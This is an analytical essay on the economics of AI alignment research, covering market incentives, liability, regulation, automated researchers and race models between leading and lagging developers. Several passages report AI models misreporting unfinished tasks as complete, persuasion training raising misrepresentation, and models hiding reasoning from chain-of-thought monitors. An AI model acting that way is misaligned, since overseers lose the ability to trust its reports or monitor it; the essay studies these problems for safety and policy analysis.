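where *m* is the number of clients and *γ* measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five clients and *γ* at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If *β* is 1, each client then wants about one and a half times as much safety training as would be best for the industry.

More competitors do not necessarily make products safer, though. With the same values, going from two clients to five reduces the safety training behind each chatbot by about 17%, provided the clients still add some safety training of their own. Each client has fewer sales, so it gains less from preventing accidents.

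In the basic model, the provider doesn't pay for accidents, so it benefits from safety only by charging more for a safer product. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $3 million and save each of five agencies $1 million. The provider and agencies together would gain $2 million. But if bargaining gives the provider half the savings, it receives only $2.5 million and loses money on the training. The agencies would together be willing to cover the shortfall, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has decided what to spend.

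Clients can make up for a provider's underinvestment in reducing ordinary chatbot errors. As long as they are adding some training themselves, the underinvestment changes who pays but not how safe the chatbots are. Clients could not do the same for superhuman systems. A travel agency can collect examples of bad cancellation advice, but it can't work out how to supervise a system more capable than people. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and covers only lesser errors that become steadily rarer with more training.

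A provider in the model invests more when it has more clients and more bargaining power. A leader is likely to have both, so it has a stronger incentive than a laggard. But in Tsoy's version with several providers, competition lowers their fees without changing how much anyone spends on safety, at least if clients find it costly to switch.

### Who has more reputation to lose

A company with more customers also has more to lose from a scandal. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer, each of which divides its training data between performance and safety, two goals that partly conflict. The established company must meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely.

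This helps the newcomer, which could match the established company's performance with a limited amount of data even if the established company had unlimited data. In one range of the results, with settings based on real language models, if the established company collected 16 times as much data as before, the newcomer would need only about 8 times as much as it had before to keep up.

A company with more reputation at stake puts more into safety, but a newcomer can catch up by holding itself to a lower standard. This might give the established company a reason to fund alignment research. In the model, the newcomer needs more data to compete when safety and performance conflict less, so research that lowers the alignment tax (the performance lost to safety) would protect the established company's position. That could hold even if the company published the results, since a newcomer that gives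 up little performance for safety has less to gain from lowering the tax.

The established company in this model is the one with the public's attention, which may not be the one with the best AI. A start-up could have the most capable AI and still face little scrutiny.

### Failures that customers do not punish

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers cannot check. Customers could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a poor strategy if a failure could be catastrophic.

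In April 2026, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described models that left difficult tasks unfinished, claimed to have completed them and played down the problems. When other copies of the model reviewed the work, they sometimes missed the cheating. Redwood Research expects developers to fix the forms of this behaviour that are easy to notice. It thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it. Much research on controlling superhuman systems is work of this kind.

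Customers may even reward an alignment failure. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. In one sales experiment, the share of pitches that misrepresented a product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. People chose the trained model's pitches over the original model's 56% of the time. The increase in misrepresentation was small, and the researchers trained the models only to persuade, which no careful developer would do. But the experiment shows how training on customer approval can make a product less honest.

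When buyers can't judge safety for themselves, they probably rely on a company's record, which favours established developers. A laggard with a safer model has a shorter record, so it would need outside auditors to vouch for it and buyers who trust those auditors. Its best opportunity may come after a leader has a public failure.

Today's customers also have little reason to pay for research on failures that would appear only in much stronger systems. Such research is difficult. Anthropic devoted much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 to hard tasks without clear right answers, and Leike reports little progress. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their work on InstructGPT did not directly address problems specific to superhuman systems. Askell and colleagues warn that if capabilities jumped suddenly, market feedback might do little to make the resulting system safe.

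Customers have even less reason to pay for safeguards when the harm falls on third parties. If a court buys a biased tool for predicting crime, defendants suffer the consequences rather than the court. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which governments can use to suppress political speech. Safeguards against this may cost a company more than they earn it, so Microsoft called for regulation that would make every company invest in them. Neither leading nor lagging developers can expect customers to pay much for this protection, and some customers may prefer a product without it.

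### Research that helps with both products and control

Some alignment research is useful both now and later. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained them to remember better, they stayed aligned for longer. Customers want a coding assistant to stay aligned during long tasks, and this would also be useful in a much more powerful system.

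Developers also want reliable AI systems for their own research, and Redwood Research considers several ways they might get them:

| How a developer improves its AI researchers | Likely benefit for controlling stronger systems |
|---|---|
| Better training data for tasks that are easy to check | Little |
| Training for high scores on simple metrics | None for work that is hard to check |
| Scalable oversight on tasks where people mostly agree | Helps with part of the problem |
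| General methods that carry good behaviour over to new tasks | Could be large, unless the models are secretly working against their developers |

A developer in a hurry might choose one of the first two, since either could be enough to speed up its work. Redwood Research concludes that commercial incentives might help a lot but will not solve the problem. These incentives are strongest for research on honesty, following instructions and preventing obvious cheating, and much weaker for detecting a model that hides its aims or supervising work that experts can't reliably judge.

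AI may reduce the staff cost of some alignment research. Anthropic reports that its automated researchers found ways to reduce deception and other benchmark-measurable failures without making models less capable, and that their best method outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. The savings will probably be largest for developers with the best models and the most chips, which gives leaders an advantage.

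### What reputation, liability and regulation add

Askell and colleagues expect reputation to motivate a company most when it cares about its long-term dealings with customers and regulators. A lagging company that may run out of money next year has less reason to protect its reputation.

Liability makes a company pay for harm that its customers would not punish. However, it weakens once the harm exceeds what the company owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and a court would make the company pay for all the damage it could afford. The table gives the most that a company concerned only with liability would spend on the precaution:

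| Company's assets | Accident costing $10 billion | Accident costing $100 billion | Accident costing $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $200 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Value to society | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion |

All three companies have the right incentive to prevent the smallest accident. To prevent the largest accident, even the richest company would spend only a tenth of what the precaution is worth, and the poorest would spend 0.2%. Liability therefore has the strongest effect on the companies with the most assets, regardless of how their models rank. A small developer with an excellent model could be the most dangerous.

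Insurance would help only up to a point, since the losses could also be too large for an insurer to cover. Askell and colleagues add that future generations cannot sue, and that a legal system might be unable to enforce a judgment after a catastrophe.

In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from clients to the provider raises the provider's fees but doesn't change its safety spending. New liability raises safety spending if more training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may reduce that spending by making the business less profitable.

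Regulation can require precautions before any harm occurs, so it does not depend on a company's ability to pay afterwards. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and that AI companies can move to countries with looser rules. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Such rules mostly require safety effort, and a developer can pass a required test without funding any research on superhuman systems unless that research is the only way to pass.

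A common rule that binds every developer would also make it harder for a laggard to gain ground by being less careful. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, the newcomer needs more data to catch up as its safety standard approaches that of the established company. Leaders may therefore have a commercial reason to support common rules. But Jagadeesan and colleagues note that compliance requirements often focus on models trained with the most resources. Under such rules, a laggard keeps much of the advantage of being less careful until it has nearly caught up.

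## Why spend before the dangerous systems exist?

Customers, courts and regulators mostly give a developer reasons to fix the systems it already sells. Research on superhuman systems costs money now and pays off only if somebody builds one, perhaps years later and perhaps at another company. To the developer that pays for it, this research is worth

*d* · *S* · (*p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · *k* · *r*)

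Here *p* is the chance that this developer builds the first dangerous system, and *r* is how much the research lowers that system's probability of catastrophic failure. *S* is what the developer would lose in the catastrophe, and *d* discounts the benefit for the years until it arrives. The term with 1 − *p* is protection from rivals' systems, where *k* is the share of the research's benefit that carries over to a system a rival builds.

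Suppose a leader has a 50% chance of building superhuman AI first and a laggard has a 10% chance. Each has $100 billion at stake, the system is five years away, and alignment research would lower its probability of failure by two percentage points. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of benefit in five years is worth 62 cents today.

| Share of the benefit that carries over to rivals' systems | Value to the leader | Value to the laggard | Ratio |
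|---|---|---|---|
| None | $621 million | $124 million | 5.0 |
| A quarter | $776 million | $404 million | 1.9 |
| Half | $931 million | $683 million | 1.4 |
| All | $1,242 million | $1,242 million | 1.0 |

If nothing carries over, only the leader would pay for a $500 million programme. If half carries over, either developer would pay for it rather than go without, and more than four fifths of the laggard's benefit would come from protection against systems it didn't build. But each would still prefer the other to pay, so a smaller gap between them does not guarantee that anyone funds the work.

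The laggard benefits from this protection only if the leader adopts its results. It also has to do the research on weaker models, so its work may carry over less well than the leader's. A developer that is short of cash and discounts at 30% a year would value the same research less than half as much.

### Reasons to start early

Some research takes time however much a lab spends on it, because experiments have to finish before anyone can build on them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, since the lab can learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. Quadrupling that computing power therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. A lab with 5% of its chips on safety research would need 45% to learn twice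 as fast and 125%, which is impossible, to learn three times as fast. Gan picked these values for illustration, but any research with returns like these takes much less computing power in total when done slowly.

Early results also protect more systems. Suppose a lab will build three generations of dangerous systems, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one discovery would halve that chance for every system built after it. The total risk is 27% without the discovery, 23% if the lab makes it just before the third generation, and 14% if the lab makes it before the first. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), on which Gan's model builds, also treats safety knowledge as a stock, but acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides.

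A developer also needs to know how hard a design will be to align before committing to it. Say a new design would earn a lab $10 billion more than its current one if the lab can align it, but lose $30 billion if it can't. If the chance of success is 70%, the lab should keep its current design, because switching would lose $2 billion on average. Research that showed beforehand whether the lab could align the new design would be worth $7 billion on average, because the lab could then switch only if it could. The same finding would be worth far less once the lab had already switched.

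OpenAI faced such a choice with its first reasoning model, o1-preview. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that the company hid the model's written reasoning from users mainly to avoid later pressure to train that reasoning to look acceptable. A model trained that way might learn to omit its bad intentions from its reasoning. Without such training, the reasoning was useful for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read it for signs of misbehaviour. Hiding the reasoning also made the model harder for rivals to copy, which Pachocki describes as a secondary reason.

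### Reasons to wait

Chain-of-thought monitoring also shows how early results can lose their value. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise. They have also become better at controlling their reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. If a result has a one-in-four chance of applying to the system that eventually matters, its expected value falls by three quarters.

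Some research can't be done until the right kind of model exists. Pachocki observes that concrete progress on alignment has generally been tied to progress in AI as a whole, and that advances in reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. This gives leading developers an advantage, since they can study each new kind of model before anyone else. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also cites Amodei's argument that better models have made safety research much more productive in the past few years.

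AI may also soon make alignment research much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid human researchers $150 an hour, while each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees. Teams of five automated researchers had up to 48 hours to reduce one kind of failure, such as deception or flattery, in a small open model. A full 48-hour run therefore cost about $960 in fees, excluding the chips for training, while one person's eight-hour day cost $1,200.

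The automated teams beat human researchers on all seven failures for which people proposed ideas, taking an average of 6.4 hours. The automated teams had an advantage in this comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

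A developer that waits can save money but risks being too late. Suppose half of the research's benefit carries over to rivals, as in the third row of the table, and a programme that costs $500 million today would cost $100 million once AI can do most of it. The leader gains $431 million by starting now. It would gain $831 million by waiting, but only if the cheaper research is ready before the dangerous system is. Waiting is therefore better for the leader if the chance of being too late is below 48%. The cut-off for the laggard is 69%, so it would accept a greater chance of being too late for the same saving.

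### Who can afford to wait for automated researchers

Developers are already planning to automate alignment research. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could also work on alignment. In a November update, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

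Claude now writes almost all of Anthropic's research code, according to *Alignment is not solved*. The post argues that an automated researcher of human ability is "in sight", and that it could work out how to align a superhuman system if people could.

OpenAI is more cautious about the pace. It warns that it cannot assume alignment will keep up with capabilities, and it expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. If AI did four fifths of the work instantly but the rest took as long as before, research would be only five times as fast.

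Judging the results may be the hardest part of alignment research to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AIs doing this research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. Nobody can safely test whether a superhuman system would cause a disaster if it had the chance, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves.

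Automated researchers may also share blind spots, since many of them would be copies of one model. If three safety tests each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they all miss the same systems, the figure is 20%. A lab that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the chance of all three failing by a factor of 25. In most sciences later experiments would expose such a mistake, but here the lab might have released the system by then.

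This weakens the case for waiting, but more for some research than for others. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing failures that existing tests can measure, and a lab could reasonably leave much of that work to AI. But a lab needs to learn how to check an automated researcher's judgement before it can trust what the AI produces.

Waiting is least risky for a leader that has a long lead and is willing to use it. With research running at five times the normal speed, a four-month lead would allow 20 months' worth of alignment work, but only if the leader stopped advancing its own systems for all four months. It would also have to deliberately move computing power to alignment. In August 2026, for example, new security restrictions cut the computing power that OpenAI used for training experiments on its Astra models by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went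 to experiments on other models.

A laggard can more safely put off research that protects only its own models than research that the leader could use. It will build its own dangerous system later, so it has longer to wait for research on its own models to become cheaper. It can also use other developers' tools, including the automated research software that Anthropic has released publicly. But the leader's system may be the greater threat to the laggard, and the laggard has no more time than the leader before that system becomes dangerous.

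### When to spend computing power on safety

Gan's model deals with an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. A lab divides a growing stock of chips among capability research, safety research and customers, starting from shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. The danger in any month is

(*h* + *g* · *v*) · exp(−*K*)

where *h* is the danger of having a model at the current level for a month, *g* is the danger of each step up in capability, and *v* is the speed of progress. Safety research adds to the stock of knowledge, *K*, which reduces both dangers from then on. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper that uses the same calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by about 64%.

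Extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers worsens their service but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives knowledge more time to build up before each new level, but also means more months of exposure at each level. In Gan's main example, an extra unit of safety computing power reduces the danger 25% more if it comes from capability research. But customers then wait longer for the finished system, so taking the computing power from them is better overall if they could use more than about 64% of the lab's chips once the system is finished.

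When customers fund safety research, it should come early. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers give up less because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with at that stage. In the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of the lab's computing power and drops back to 5% halfway to the final level of capability.

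The early schedule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received over the 18 months. A constant safety share of about 15% causes the same loss to customers and lowers the probability only to 58%. If the starting probability is 25%, the early schedule lowers it to 14%.

These inputs are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that figure to 40%. The advice to spend early could also be wrong if safety research became more than about three times as productive during the period, which automated researchers might make possible.

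Gan models a regulator choosing for one lab and leaves competition between labs to a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Competitive position could still matter, because computing power for safety research can come from either serving customers or capability research. A developer with many customers can serve them less without slowing its next model. A laggard with few customers would have to take most of the computing power from capability research and fall further behind. Serving customers less can also weaken a developer's competitive position, since they may leave.

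### What society should spend

The economist Charles Jones works out how much a whole society should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives the condition

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* · *δ* · *V*

where *s* is the share of income to spend and *δ* is the risk of extinction. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *V*, the answer is about 1.8% of income.

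Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years and that spending can at most halve. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%. Spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33%, typically because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. If the danger is 20 years away instead of ten, the best annual share falls to 10.2% because the spending can be spread over more years.

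Jones's figures cover spending on anything that reduces the risk, including alignment research. They still show how much of the benefit a developer ignores if it considers only its own losses. Jones values an American life at $10 million, so removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $100,000 to each American, or about $34 trillion to 340 million people. The same reduction is worth $1 billion to a lab with $100 billion at stake. Valuing the lives of 5,000 employees at the same rate adds only $0.5 billion.

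In the earlier example, moving from laggard to leader made early research at most five times as valuable to a developer. The benefit to Americans is about 34,000 times the benefit to the developer, so even a leader with strong private reasons to start early would spend far too little. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would fall most heavily on the developers with the most computing power, whether or not their models were ahead.

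## How the size of a lead changes the choice of safety

In the calculations for early research, each developer's chance of building the first dangerous system was fixed. In a race, that chance also depends on how careful the developer is, because a rival can catch up while the developer takes precautions. Race models describe how much safety a developer chooses when it is ahead, behind or level. Most of them cover safety effort or restraint, so their results need adapting before they apply to alignment research.

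### A race that the highest score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its progress score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI and the race ends. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

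A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by going just below *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. It therefore undercuts the leader only if

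*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader does best with the highest level of safety that gives the laggard no reason to undercut it:

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.4, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.1 and would prefer that small chance of a safe win to losing. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The laggard could still win with a safety level just under 0.3, but it has no reason to, because its expected payoff from losing is already 0.3. At this enmity, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to choose complete safety.

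In this model, a lead of 1 equals the time a team would save by dropping every precaution. If that is ten months, a three-month lead is 0.3. If it is 20 months, the same three-month lead is only 0.15 and allows half as much safety.

### What the teams know about each other

The result is different if nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research at the time was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. They assume that each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *μ*. Cutting safety by a small amount then raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, which matters in the one race in *n* that it wins. These effects balance when

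*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

where *n* is the number of teams. Position has no effect here, because leaders and laggards don't know which they are.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1

When teams know only their own capability, stronger teams are more careful because they expect to win, but they can't respond to the actual gap. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.45 if it knows only its own capability, but just 0.1 if it can also see its rival's. If the capabilities are 0.4 and 0.1 instead, seeing the gap raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.3.

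The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capabilities (*μ*) | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Compared with knowing only their own, knowing both can raise or lower the risk. It raises the risk when capabilities vary widely, because two teams are then more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

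### When the leader can lose

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make victory uncertain. They model two countries, and a country whose score is higher by *g* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*mg*))

where *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 60% chance of winning if *m* is 4 and a 73% chance if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. In an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager suggest that decisiveness would be high if developers could reach transformative AI by scaling up known methods, and low if nobody knew which methods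 would work.

If both countries know the gap and enmity is 1, the model gives these choices:

| Decisiveness | Lead | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 60% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 68% | 35% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 71% | 71% |
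| 10 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 82% | 51% |

The laggard always takes fewer precautions than the leader. The overall danger is greatest when the two developers are level, and it falls as the lead grows because the leader becomes much more careful and is more likely to win, even though the laggard becomes more reckless.

Falling behind can lead a developer to choose more safety. With an enmity of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 10, evenly matched rivals both choose a safety level of 0.40. If one falls behind by 0.3, it raises its safety to 0.45 and the leader raises its own to 0.64. A laggard that finds its rival's success acceptable has less reason to put that success at risk.

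### Whether to reveal a lead

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on decisiveness. In their main example, in which enmity is 0.9, open information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. Rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply when they discover they are close, especially if a tiny advantage decides the race. In the published article, they prove that complete ignorance is always at least as safe as each side knowing only its own capability, but they make no general claim like this about open information.

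They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without proving it, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. But the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, openly revealed a close race, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases fit the model loosely, but they show countries speeding up more clearly than cutting precautions.

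Frontier developers reveal part of their position through benchmark scores. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) explains that a safety warning can reveal more, because advanced projects are more likely to find dangerous capabilities. Suppose a quarter of projects find such capabilities, and 80% of those projects are far advanced, compared with 40% of the others. A rival would at first estimate a 50% chance that a given lab is far advanced. If labs always reported such findings, a warning would raise that estimate to 80%. That might be enough to make the rival bring forward its next training run, so a lab that expects this reaction has a reason to withhold the warning.

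### When a wide gap is more dangerous

In both models, a longer lead made the race safer, provided that everyone could see the lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a longer lead can also make the race more dangerous. In their model, two countries gradually learn about a technology until they can use it safely. Before then, each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The country that is behind can win by deploying early, but doing so can also cause a disaster.

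In an example based on their values, the laggard's best version has a 9% chance of winning the race in each period and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. The leader can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better, with a 19% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. Each country has a 1% chance per period of reaching the next level of knowledge. What they do depends on enmity:

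| Enmity | Leader | Laggard | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.1 | Waits | Waits | 0% |
| About 0.1 to 0.54 | Deploys the safer version | Waits | 5% |
| Above about 0.54 | Deploys the safer version | Deploys its best version | 29% |

If the laggard caught up in the last case, it could switch to the safer version too, and the risk would fall from 29% to about 5%. So the most dangerous laggard is one that badly wants to win and is close enough to have a chance. A laggard too far behind to win even by being reckless has no reason to try, and the overall risk is then often lowest.

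This result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' mainly because of what a laggard can do. In their model, a careful leader keeps the laggard from ever building anything, so the laggard's recklessness matters only as a threat. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can act on that recklessness. It also has no moderately safe way to compete when it is behind, but gains one as it catches up. Which model fits AI better depends partly on whether a trailing developer could cause a catastrophe with a system weaker than the leader's.

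A large lead can also make the leader willing to pause for safety while its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause to make their system safe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, it allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. If the harm is one and a half times the benefit, the prize for winning is large and there is little uncertainty about the technology, evenly matched rivals both race. Under the same conditions, a country with a lead of 0.2 in the model's units pauses even though the other races. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it accepts this because it becomes much less likely to cause a catastrophe itself. The laggard would also pause only if a catastrophe were more than about 3.6 times as bad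 as victory is good.

### Assumptions that could change the result

The assumption of a single winner looks weak for AI, since a company that comes second still has a system to sell. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. Each country free rides, because part of the benefit of its safety goes to a rival whose success it values less. If both countries' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither country knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. When each country knows its own capability and enmity is lower, moderately strong countries may be the most dangerous, because the weakest expect to lose and so become more careful.

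In the model in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the least careful player sets the risk for everyone. A player that is more careful than its rivals gives up strength without making anyone safer, so all of them end up equally careless. If two players each value victory only a tenth as much as they fear disaster, the probability of catastrophe is about 7% when being stronger matters moderately to winning, and 42% when it matters ten times as much. Polborn's players differ in how much they want to win but not in capability, so the model doesn't compare leaders with laggards. It does suggest that a leader's caution may achieve little if a reckless rival can keep going. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra rivals usually add to the danger, while Polborn finds that the danger can be highest with two players.

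Another assumption in these models is that safety always slows progress. This is wrong for safety work that makes a product more useful, as with InstructGPT, and Tsoy's travel agencies paid for safety because it lowered their costs. If the first 0.4 of safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues didn't slow progress, then with an enmity of 1, evenly matched rivals would choose 0.4 instead of 0, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 would choose 0.7 instead of 0.3. The size of the lead would then affect only the precautions that customers don't pay for.

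Most of these models also have each side choose once, whereas real developers can see what a rival does and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a leader can pause until its rival catches up. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested repeated choices on 338 people playing in pairs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

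In the experiment, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. But this was an exploratory finding, after the planned tests had found no effect. In the fullest analysis the effect was only just statistically significant, and it reversed for players who had just chosen the unsafe option. The opponent's previous choice was a more reliable predictor. Only the player who took the risk suffered the setback, so the experiment provides little evidence about a disaster that everyone would share.

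### If rivals can copy the research

Emery-Xu and colleagues sometimes call *s* "safety research", but in their main model a country's safety protects only its own system, so *s* is safety effort. Alignment research can also benefit rivals and has large upfront costs. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), this combination probably leads competing companies to do too little of it.

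The model of Armstrong and colleagues can be extended to include such research. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and the leader can give up 0.1 of its lead to find a new alignment method. Without the research, the chance of disaster is 40%. With it, the chance depends on what the method does and whether the laggard can use it:

| What the method does | Laggard copies it | Leader keeps it secret |
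|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2 to a system's safety at no cost in progress | 60% | 20% |
| Halves the progress that each precaution costs | 20% | 0% |

If the laggard copies the first method, the leader ends up worse off than if it had done no research. The method makes cutting corners less dangerous for the laggard, so the leader has to drop some of its own precautions to stay ahead. The second method is worth finding even if the laggard copies it, because it makes it harder to catch up by cutting corners. A leader therefore has more reason to publish work that lowers the alignment tax than work that makes a carelessly built system somewhat safer. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 60% in all four cases, so secrecy makes no difference.

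In this extension, the leader always wins, so making the laggard's system safer does not protect the leader. That protection is one of the main reasons for publishing. Sharing the first method would look better if the laggard could win, or could cause a disaster even if it lost.

Stafford and colleagues find a similar problem with shared safety advances, which they call risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and deploying the most powerful version carries a 25% risk of disaster, so both countries wait unless the laggard catches up. The overall risk is about 4%. If research cut the risk from deployment to 15%, both would deploy immediately and the overall risk would rise to about 16%. At higher enmity, they may already be deploying, in which case the same research makes them safer. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore what happens when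 every developer learns of a safety breakthrough. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical research alone may not be enough.

A developer also has to fund alignment research long before it knows how close the final race will be. This is closest to the case in which no developer knows its own capability or its rivals', where leaders and laggards choose the same level of safety. A developer that knows it has a lead of several months can use it for more testing or a delayed release, but by then it may be too late to start research that takes years.

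## What happens when leaders and laggards can respond to each other

When developers can watch and respond to one another, a leader that slows down can speed up again if a rival gets close. Economists began studying such contests in the early 1980s, starting with companies racing for a patent.

### When a laggard gives up

Only the winner of a patent race gets the prize, so a company that expects to lose should stop spending. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed that a laggard should drop out if the leader can be sure of staying ahead until the end. To stay in the race, even a laggard that is close behind needs some way to become the favourite, such as a discovery that would let it jump past the leader.

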